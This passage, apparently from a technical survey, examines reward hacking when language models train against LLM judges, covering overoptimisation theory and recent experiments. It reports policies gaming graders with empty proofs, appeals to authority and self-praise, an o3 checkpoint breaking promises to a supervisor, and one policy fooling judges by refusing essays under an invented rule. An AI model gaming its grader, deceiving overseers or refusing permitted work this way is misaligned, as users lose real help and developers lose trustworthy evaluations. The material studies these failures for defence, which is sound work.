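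*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL limit can fail to protect against such errors when they are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose that, under the starting policy, the error is heavy-tailed and makes the score heavy-tailed too, while true quality is light-tailed. Then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. As the limit approaches zero, the gain in quality must also approach zero, however high the score is. This result does not require the error to be independent of quality.

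The proof raises the total probability of answers scoring above some large t to c/t, for a fixed c. Suppose the chance of a score above t is initially 1/t³ and c is 10. With t = 1,000, that chance rises from one in a billion to 1%. The average score rises by about 15, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the chance rises to one in 100,000 and the average score again rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If quality follows a bell curve, the σ√(2K) limit in the previous section implies that a policy this close to the start can improve quality by at most 0.024 standard deviations.

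This trick doesn't work with a light tail. If the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), the same change requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats whether t is 1,000 or 1,000,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the tail is light, limiting the KL divergence always limits the average score.

They also prove that quality can grow without bound as the KL penalty β weakens, provided that error and quality are independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper limit. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's probability by exp(S/β), where the score S is the sum of quality X and error Z, so this factor equals exp(X/β) · exp(Z/β). When X and Z are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of quality, so the policy ends up with the same quality as if the judge were perfect. The error's only harm is to add some KL divergence that doesn't improve quality. Strictly,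 this result needs tails that fall faster than any exponential, as a bell curve's do. If the error's tail is exactly exponential, no best policy exists once β is small enough, and the score can grow without limit through the error alone.

The theorem about heavy tails proves that a bad policy exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in practice. They examined the scores that two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, gave to tens of thousands of texts. Most of the distributions were close to a bell curve, and one, for random strings of tokens, was ambiguous. They then searched for strings that the larger model scored too highly. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of reward for 13 nats of KL divergence, far less reward per nat than ordinary selection gives.

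An LLM judge's score from 1 to 10 can't have a heavy tail, because it has a maximum, but it can still mislead if many answers score near that maximum. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, call this crowding a "heavy tail", which is a different meaning from Kwa's. In their tests on maths and multiple-choice questions, with reward-model scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, the accuracy of best-of-n often fell back as n grew towards 1,024. According to their analysis, picking the top-scoring answer works well when high scores are rare, and a more cautious rule is safer when they are common. The amount of crowding varied widely between prompts, so no single rule suited them all.

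### Errors that depend on the answer

If a judge's errors are independent of answer quality, selecting high-scoring answers can't lower expected quality, however large the errors are, because a better answer is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass a given score threshold. Some policies do end up worse than they began, as the legal model in the previous section did. In those cases, either the judge's errors favoured worse answers or the training process itself lowered quality.

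Even an error that averages zero at every level of quality can cause overoptimisation if its size varies. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The judge is exactly right about answers more than 1 from the average, good or bad. For the mediocre answers in between, it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. Working through the numbers, answers that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, but answers that score above 3 average only 0.34. Few answers are good enough to earn a 3 honestly, so mediocre answers with lucky scores fill most of the places. As the threshold rises further, average quality slowly climbs towards 1 and never passes it. (Kwa and colleagues put this limit at 0, but the better mediocre answers need less luck, so they come to dominate.)

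Kwa and colleagues think a dependence like this explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though reward models seem to be light-tailed. Optimising for the judge's errors may produce features that people dislike. They say the explanation could instead be that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

Real judges can violate the independence assumption in many ways. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes a judge as compressing many aspects of quality into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score. If the fabricated proof is easier to write, optimisation tends to favour it. The judge's error is then largest on the answers that are easiest for the policy to produce.

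### Why almost every judge is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that judges whose scores can never rise while quality falls are rare. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot only chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

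A language model chooses probabilities over answers, which makes the condition much stricter. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with true qualities of 0, 1 and 10, and a judge ranks them correctly but scores them 0, 9 and 10. A policy that gives the worst and best answers half the time each has an average quality of 5 and an average score of 5. Switching to a policy that always gives the middle answer raises the average score to 9 but lowers the average quality to 1.

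A policy's average score is linear in the probabilities it gives to answers, so a judge has to get the relative gaps between answers right as well as their order. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies leaves room for small changes of probability in every direction, the two rewards in an unhackable pair must rank all the policies in the same order, or one of them must give every policy the same average score. This still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the proxy's maximum, because that set also leaves room for small changes. With a finite list of policies, such as ten saved checkpoints, other unhackable pairs always exist.

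Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict, and a hackable judge may do no harm. In the three-answer example, a policy that fully maximises the score gives the best answer every time. The practical concerns are whether true quality falls during training and how good the final policy is.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, describe training that had a bad result even though neither reward was wrong. They gave a small model one reward for correct maths answers and another for short ones, and added the two together. Asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, the trained model replied only with 1, but the correct answer is 4. A larger model trained on the simple sum answered 22% of problems correctly at least once in four attempts, compared with 58% when brevity was rewarded only if the answer was correct.

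### What a correlation can guarantee

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a score a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with true quality over the starting policy's behaviour. It defines reward hacking as optimising for such a proxy and ending up with a policy that has lower true quality than the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues. Under this definition, a policy whose true quality has fallen from its peak but is still above the starting policy's is overoptimised but does not count as a case of reward hacking.

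One of their examples is a traffic simulator that uses average speed as the proxy for short journeys. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But a policy trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway moving while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

How much true quality must improve depends on the correlation, ρ, and on the chi-squared divergence, χ². To compute χ², take the ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), average it over answers from the new policy and subtract 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the starting policy,

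gain in quality ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ

The standardised score equals ρ times quality plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with quality. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of the remainder can rise by at most √χ². Any gain in score beyond the remainder's contribution must come from quality.

The bound needs no assumption about the shape of the errors, but it stops guaranteeing a gain at fairly small n. For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) if no two answers tie. With a correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed scores, the guaranteed gain is 0.44 standard deviations at n = 4 and 0.19 at n = 16, and there is no guarantee from n = 22 onwards. Actual quality may well continue to improve beyond that point, but a correlation measured on ordinary answers no longer guarantees it.

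Laidlaw and colleagues argue for penalising √χ² instead of KL because it increases much more when the new policy favours answers that the starting policy would hardly ever write. An answer that has become a million times more probable contributes its new probability times 13.8 to the KL divergence, and its new probability times a million to χ². In the heavy-tailed example above, moving the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 cuts the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but raises χ² from about 100,000 to about 100 million. As long as the score has a finite variance, a limit on χ² limits how far the average score can rise.

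Laidlaw and colleagues' evidence from language models is weaker than the theory. They used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy, and trained five times with each penalty. At the best penalty strength, the median true reward was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the starting policy and 9.16 with no penalty. Both penalties were far better than none, but the 0.13 gap between them is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, so χ² may have no real advantage here. They did not train a policy on the large model for comparison because, with enough optimisation, policies could hack that model too.

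Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested a related family of penalties, the Rényi divergences, which include KL and log(1 + χ²). They made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping the sign. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed. Penalties further from KL gave steadier curves. The powers do not change the order of the answers, so best-of-n would have made the same choices with the original scores. Stretching the scores can do harm only in methods that use their size, such as reinforcement learning.

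### What a different judge can correct

Using another judge, or several, corrects only the errors that the judges don't share. In the equal-variance example, quality rises by half a point for each point of a single judge's score. Averaging two judges with independent noise halves the error variance, which raises this gain to 0.67 points, and averaging four raises it to 0.80. If half of each judge's error variance is shared by all the judges, the gain is 0.57 with two judges and 0.62 with four, and it can't exceed 0.67 with any number of judges.

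This calculation still assumes that the judges' shared error is unrelated to quality. If all the judges overrate long answers, averaging their scores removes the random noise that partly hid this bias and gives the policy a clearer signal to write longer answers.

A second judge can show how much the first overrated a selected answer, but only if their errors are independent. The best of 100 in the earlier example scored 3.55 with the first judge. A new judge with independent noise would give it 1.77 on average, which is its true quality, so the drop shows how much of the first score was luck. If both judges overrate long answers, the second score is also too high, and the drop understates the first judge's error.

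## How a policy finds a judge's weaknesses during training

Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of answers that the policy samples, so even a serious flaw in the judge does no harm until the policy happens to write an answer that triggers it and the judge rewards that answer. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used this fact to predict, before training, which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit first.

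### One weakness from first sample to dominance

The judges in their experiments compare the policy's answer to a maths problem with a reference answer and decide whether the two match. Even with the reference available, some judges accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a lone punctuation mark or an opening phrase that promises reasoning and then stops. Earlier tests had measured how often judges accept such patterns. Lyu and colleagues also measured how often the policy writes them, and combined the two in a quantity they call exposure:

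exposure = N × propensity × false-positive rate

N is the number of answers the policy writes in one training step, and propensity is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern. Exposure is therefore the average number of times the pattern is rewarded per step at the start of training.

In one run, the policy wrote 256 answers per step, eight for each of 32 problems. About 2.1% did no maths and just claimed, with an appeal to authority, to be correct. The judge accepted this claim on 61% of test problems, so its exposure (the expected number of accepted answers per step) was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.33. Another 0.6% alluded to a proof without giving one. The judge accepted these empty proofs 90% of the time, but they were rarer, so their exposure was only about 1.4. The claims of authority spread first, although someone who had tested only the judge would have expected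 the empty proofs to.

Each time a pattern is rewarded, the policy becomes more likely to write it, so it earns rewards faster. Lyu and colleagues count a pattern as exploited once the share of outputs that are wrong, use the pattern and fool the judge has risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row. The claims of authority met this criterion at step 60. In six runs of this kind, the winning pattern had earned 378 to 670 rewards by the time it met the criterion, at 2.1 to 3.4 times its starting rate. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates the same "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the strategies a policy happens to try first can determine what it learns.

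A policy can replace its first exploit with another later in training. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the run with a different random seed, claims of authority became established at step 50 and empty proofs at step 70, and by step 300 the empty proofs had replaced the claims. GRPO rewards an answer for scoring above its group's average. Once most of a group consists of claims that the judge accepts 61% of the time, a pattern that it accepts 90% of the time beats the average. In the original run, the policy had stopped writing empty proofs by that point, so they could not replace the claims. Exposure predicts the first exploit, while later ones depend more on the false-positive rate and on which patterns the policy still writes.

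### How well exposure predicts the first exploit

The policy in these experiments, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never writes such answers by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers fell into any of the 14 families of patterns that Lyu and colleagues studied. Even a judge that accepted all of them would reward one only about every 36 steps.

Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with examples of the patterns. Each family of patterns made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the training examples. They prepared three versions of the policy and rotated the percentages so that every family appeared once at each. This made a pattern's frequency independent of how readily the judges accepted it, which real training data would not guarantee.

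The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps each, with seven judges and no KL penalty. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 runs and the highest propensity in 2, but in 5 runs it had neither.

The false-positive rate, which can be measured by testing the judge alone, predicts fairly well which patterns a policy will exploit. When a pattern that the policy exploited was compared with one that it did not, the false-positive rate was higher for the exploited pattern 94% of the time, and exposure was higher 97% of the time. The false-positive rate is much worse at predicting which of the exploited patterns will spread first.

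Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with a rule blocking one pattern, as a developer might do after discovering an exploit. Exposure predicted the new winner in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the two runs where they blocked the original winner, another pattern took hold only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had.

### Why the more accurate judge did worse

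One of the judges is a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, and another is a version of it that other researchers had fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers from the policy, at 97.9% against 93.3%. But on hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in only one of three.

The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone punctuation mark on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original judge, and an empty opening phrase on 61%, compared with 37%. An accuracy test on ordinary answers can't reveal this difference, because those answers rarely contain these patterns.

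A judge can also be both accurate and robust. A third judge scored 98.5% on ordinary answers and accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. A much larger judge from 2026, with 35 billion parameters, accepted a lone punctuation mark on 85% of problems but almost no other pattern. Developers therefore have to test each judge on the patterns, because its accuracy and size don't show which ones it will accept.

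### Why exploits spread only on hard problems

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred in runs on hard problems, which the untrained policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. In runs on easy problems, which it solved five to seven times, even patterns with an exposure of 9.4 did not spread. The judges accepted pattern answers at the same rate, 14.7%, on hard and easy problems.

The difference comes mostly from the way GRPO compares answers within a group. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted answer gets the reward

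√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

An accepted answer has an advantage of 2.47 when the judge accepts only one answer out of eight, and 0.54 when it accepts six. These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven rather than eight. In the first ten steps, the judges that policies could exploit accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of the answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore carried about 2.6 times as much weight on hard problems as on easy ones.

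Rejected exploits matter too, because a rejection lowers a pattern's probability. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, the effect on a pattern is proportional to

(false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

For claims of authority, which have a false-positive rate of 0.61, this is about 1.0 when q is 0.21 and slightly negative when q is 0.64. The policy gains nothing from cheating on easy problems, because an honest attempt is at least as likely to earn the reward.

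Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, but an accepted exploit would still carry about twice as much weight on hard problems as on easy ones, because most of the difference comes from subtracting the group's mean. The mix of sources also differed between the hard and easy problems, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

### Limits of the prediction

Lyu and colleagues trained one small policy on maths problems with whole-number answers and looked only for patterns that other researchers had already described. A larger policy could find exploits that no one has described, and researchers can't calculate the exposure of a pattern they haven't thought of. The 12 exploited runs started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not fully independent tests.

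Planting the patterns is the most artificial part of the experiments. In the main runs, the patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and a policy without planted patterns exploited nothing in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six further tests, including the worked example above, with only two patterns making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with either the false-positive rate or the propensity, and the predictions from exposure were correct in all six. These tests support the formula at more realistic proportions, but they don't show how a policy comes to write such answers in ordinary training. Contaminated fine-tuning data is one plausible cause. Lyu and colleagues cite a study of coding tasks in which cheating in about 1% of the examples was enough for it to resurface during reinforcement learning.

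### Injecting one bias at a time

Anyone who read the answers in those experiments would notice the cheating at once. Judges that grade open-ended answers with a rubric have subtler weaknesses, often several at a time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

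The bias term covers everything the judge rewards that doesn't make the answer better. In ordinary training nobody can observe the terms separately, so Wang and colleagues built a test environment, CHERRL, that adds a bias of known size. One LLM judge grades each answer against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge checks for a single feature and adds 0.5 if it is present. The policy trains on the sum, and the researchers record the two parts separately.

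The rubric score is a proxy for true quality, but the judge that assigns it has its own biases. On a sample that two of the researchers graded by hand, the rubric score differed from their scores by 0.095 on average.

Wang and colleagues used four features: particular words, a warm closing tone, praise of the answer within the answer, and a fixed structure. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They dated its onset to the step at which two measures had each passed a threshold: the gap between the two scores, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset step.

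| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical questions | Warm closing tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed structure | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
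| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

The benchmarks separately test the skill that each policy was supposed to learn. Before training, the policy scored 42.8 on the medical benchmark and 31.7 on the instruction benchmark. Training without an added bias raised these scores to 47.4 and 33.3. All three biased runs on instructions left the policy with a lower score than before training. On medical questions, the policies trained with the word and tone biases kept a small part of the gain seen without an added bias, while the policy that learned to praise itself scored well below 42.8.

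### What makes a bias easy to find and easy to use

Wang and colleagues distinguish a bias's discoverability (how soon hacking begins) from its exploitability (how fast the behaviour then spreads). They explain discoverability with an odds ratio calculated from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. The ratio is the odds that a successful answer contains the feature the judge favours, divided by the same odds for an unsuccessful answer. For self-praise the ratio was a little over a half, so self-praise was considerably less common among successful answers than among unsuccessful ones. Training on the rubric score makes successful answers more likely, along with features that tend to accompany them, and tends to work against features that accompany unsuccessful answers.

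In the table, the policy mostly took longer to find biases with lower odds ratios, but there are only six runs. Wang and colleagues also retrained two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. With both bonuses, the policy found the word bias on medical questions more than 180 steps sooner than the structure bias on instructions, even though the word bias had a lower odds ratio. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the relation holds for every size of bonus.

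How common a feature is overall may explain part of the timing. An odds ratio doesn't measure this, because it compares good answers with bad ones. The bonus in CHERRL is like a flaw that raises the score nearly every time, so by the reasoning behind exposure, the features that the policy already writes most often should spread first. Wang and colleagues suggest something similar for the two runs without hacking, which rewarded a warm tone in the instruction task and a fixed structure in medical answers. Both features are rare in those settings, and the policy might have found them in a longer run, but nobody has tested this.

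The fixed structure was also slow to spread once the policy had found it. With every other bias, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. To find out why, Wang and colleagues prompted the untrained policy to produce each feature. It used the particular words every time and included self-praise in 95% of attempts, but produced the required structure in only 66%. A larger bonus didn't help, as the share of structured answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% with all three bonus sizes. The policy's ability seems to have been the limit, so a more capable policy might exploit the same judge faster.

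Such changes are hard to notice in single answers. An LLM monitor that read samples from 16 training steps, one step at a time, missed the hacking in three of the six runs, even when it could see the scores. LLM agents that could compare answers from early and late in training detected it in all six. The best agent's estimate of when the hacking began was off by 20 steps on average.

### Exploiting a judge by rewriting the prompt

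A system can learn to exploit a judge without any change to the model's weights. In prompt optimisation, one language model reads another's answers and the judge's verdicts, then rewrites the other model's prompt. The process keeps the new prompt if the score improves.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running such loops in production, mostly to review contracts. One judge checked whether an agent's explanation of a faulty clause agreed with a human reviewer's, and weighted certain keywords heavily. Although nobody had told the optimiser about the keywords, it rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate containing them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent did not get better at finding faulty clauses.

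This is a field report, based on one model family and single runs. Wahi's test sets had between 9 and 100 cases, and rerunning a set usually changed the result by at most one case. In the smallest set, one case is worth about 11 percentage points, so a rise of 57 points is unlikely to be due to chance. One company's experience can't establish how often such loops exploit their judges.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) studied the effect in controlled experiments. In one task, a model had to build a chain of words in which each neighbouring pair belongs to a common phrase, then list possible objections to its own solution. An LLM judge read the whole response, including the objections, before deciding whether each pair was valid, so a model could score better by leaving out the objections. Across this task and two others, optimising the prompt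 generally raised the proxy reward and the rate of hacking while lowering the true reward. However, Biddulph and Carroll had told the optimising models to look for exploits, because the models otherwise seemed reluctant to suggest any. The optimised prompts usually stated the exploit plainly, which made it easier to detect than in models trained with reinforcement learning, whose written reasoning often didn't mention it.

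The fact that a policy rarely writes a pattern the judge rewards probably gives less protection in prompt optimisation than in reinforcement learning. A policy trained with GRPO has to write the pattern by chance before the judge can reward it, but a model that optimises prompts can study past verdicts, guess what the judge rewards and put it straight into the prompt.

### A single quirk or a habit of pleasing the grader

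If praising itself raises a policy's score, training makes the praise more common. The policy may come to end every answer this way without learning anything about its judge. A policy could also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and providing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking and measure it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

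Reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding model that has learned to skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about reward. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, may behave well as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour. It then acts just like a model that aims to do what its developers intend, so observing it in ordinary use won't reveal the difference.

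Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about graders and users. They wrote two versions of thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and fine-tuned one copy of a model on each version. In one version, the grader prefers a compact way of building lists in Python and users prefer an ordinary loop. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The more the two copies' code differs in the direction of their graders' preferences, the more reward-seeking the model is. The documents need to mention both parties because a model that learns only the grader's preference may assume that users share it. Stating the preference in the prompt works badly because models often suspect a test.

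Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which they attribute to that model's weak training.

They then tested four saved checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints favoured the grader more in conflicts with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their behaviour in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some tasks and mixed on others.

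The grader described in the documents strongly affected how honestly a late checkpoint behaved. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can't complete its task without it. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. In both conditions, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. A second test, which tempted the models to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

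Learning to cheat may also encourage reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack its rewards. On the list-building test, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the unmodified model and 86 in the hacking one. A version of Kimi K2.5 also trained to hack changed far less, consistent with Redwood's view that it had learned hacking less thoroughly.

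*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to explain why reward-seeking might develop. A quirk earns reward only where a grader has a particular flaw, while reasoning about what the grader will reward can earn reward in every environment. In the toy model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail over quirks, even if the policy rarely reasons that way at first.

Most of the evidence from o3 comes from coding tasks. The test with falsified reports suggests that the tendency extends beyond coding, but it doesn't show directly that policies trained on LLM judges of essays or advice become reward-seeking. If they do, replacing the judge will help less than it does against a quirk. A quirk such as self-praise stops earning reward once the new judge ignores it, but a reward-seeking policy will look for what the new judge prefers. Højmark and colleagues raise a similar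 concern, that training against bad behaviour may teach the model only that this grader penalises it.

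## How the kind of judge used for training changes the result

Lyu and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't show how reliable it will be in training. The direct way to compare judges is to train a policy on each one and look at what the policies write.

### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score with judges that give the score at once. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. They used these scores to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges.

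The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, a method called distillation, and then underwent reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. The reinforcement learning mostly fixed formatting, reducing the share of malformed outputs, such as those that never stopped, from 5–10% to less than 1%.

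Liu and colleagues then trained three small policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) against these judges with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps and without a KL penalty. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, so a judge that split its probability between 6 and 7 could return 6.4. Training against reasoning judges takes a lot of compute. The policy ran on 32 GPUs, and the judge needed another 32.

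The choice of judge seemed to matter little on a fixed test set. Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge using Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Based on these scores, someone would probably choose the larger judge, which is slightly more accurate and doesn't spend time on reasoning.

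In training, the larger judge did far worse. All the policies came to score highly with their training judges, and most of those trained on non-reasoning judges reached the maximum of 9. But when the gold judge scored answers to 1,000 new prompts, the scores of the policies trained on non-reasoning judges rose and then collapsed, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The scores of the policies trained on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept climbing, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

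### High scores from deceptive answers

A sudden jump in score late in training is a reason to read the answers. Liu and colleagues read roughly 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it consistently refused the request, invented a rule that forbade it, and added a note approving its own refusal. Such an answer was useless to a user who had asked for an essay, so true quality was close to zero while both the proxy score and the gold score were near their highest.

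This pattern misled the gold judge even though its prompt already contained a warning about answers written to win a high score. Liu and colleagues had added the warning after seeing such answers in early trials. They then rewrote the prompt several times, with rules aimed at this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The benchmark's prompts and pairwise format also differed from those in training. The 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing prompts, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3, 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1% on the harder, mostly technical prompts. The two Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues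 attribute to the models those policies started from.

Both kinds of judge failed, but the failure of the reasoning judges was harder to detect. A developer who checked all these policies with gpt-oss-120b would have rejected the ones trained on non-reasoning judges and released the deceptive ones. A likely explanation is that a judge distilled from the gold judge's reasoning also picks up its weaknesses, so the same answers get undeserved high scores from both. A non-reasoning judge makes more errors that the gold judge doesn't share, and a policy that exploits those errors scores lower with the gold judge. Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation directly, and it doesn't account for the result with GPT-4.1, which they had not distilled into any of the judges.

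The experiment also can't show whether policies trained with reasoning judges ever gave better answers. The policies' gold scores rose slowly before the jump, and some of that rise may have been real improvement. Without human ratings, we can't tell how the best early checkpoint from a reasoning judge compares with the best one from a non-reasoning judge.

### What made the difference between judges

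Liu and colleagues varied the judges in several ways to find out why some policies kept high gold scores. The table lists the main results for judges that give single scores.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
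| 8B, distilled reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, distilled, medium effort | 86.0 | Mixed, lower on average |
| 8B, distilled, low effort | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking |

Three of these judges agree with the gold judge almost equally, at about 86, but the policies trained with them had three different outcomes. The judge with the highest agreement produced policies that collapsed. Within this set, then, agreement on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of the result of training.

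All policies trained with non-reasoning judges had collapsed by the end of training, though larger judges gave a higher peak and a later collapse. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of KL penalty with the 14-billion-parameter judge, and none prevented the collapse. Policies also declined when trained with a very small reasoning judge (1.7 billion parameters), though less badly than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

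Giving the non-reasoning judge rubrics did not substitute for reasoning, as the policies trained against it still collapsed. The gold judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the non-reasoning judge saw it both during its own training and when scoring the policy. The rubrics raised agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 for an untuned 14-billion-parameter judge and from 87.8 to 89.7 for a fine-tuned one.

Distillation seems to have been essential. Judges that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without seeing the gold judge's reasoning, led to the same rise and fall as non-reasoning judges, even though leaving out distillation lowered the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement by less than one point. Policies trained on the high-effort judge, which wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per answer, had better gold scores on average than those trained on the medium- and low-effort judges,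 which wrote about 200 and 43. These results fit the idea that the policy did well with the gold judge because its training judge was a close copy. They don't show that more reasoning makes a judge harder to fool, since the deceptive policies were trained on high-effort judges.

Pairwise judging produced the same pattern. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat, and judging every pair made training about six times as slow. Liu and colleagues tried this only with 8-billion-parameter judges and the Llama policy. The policy trained on the non-reasoning judge hacked its reward severely, while the one trained on the reasoning judge scored highly with the gold judge, again by deceiving it. On Arena-Hard, the policy trained on the reasoning judge scored 90.8% for creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%.

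### A weak and a strong judge with the same rubrics

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the judge gave a single overall score. Many developers instead have the judge apply a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, tested how much the judge matters when it applies a rubric.

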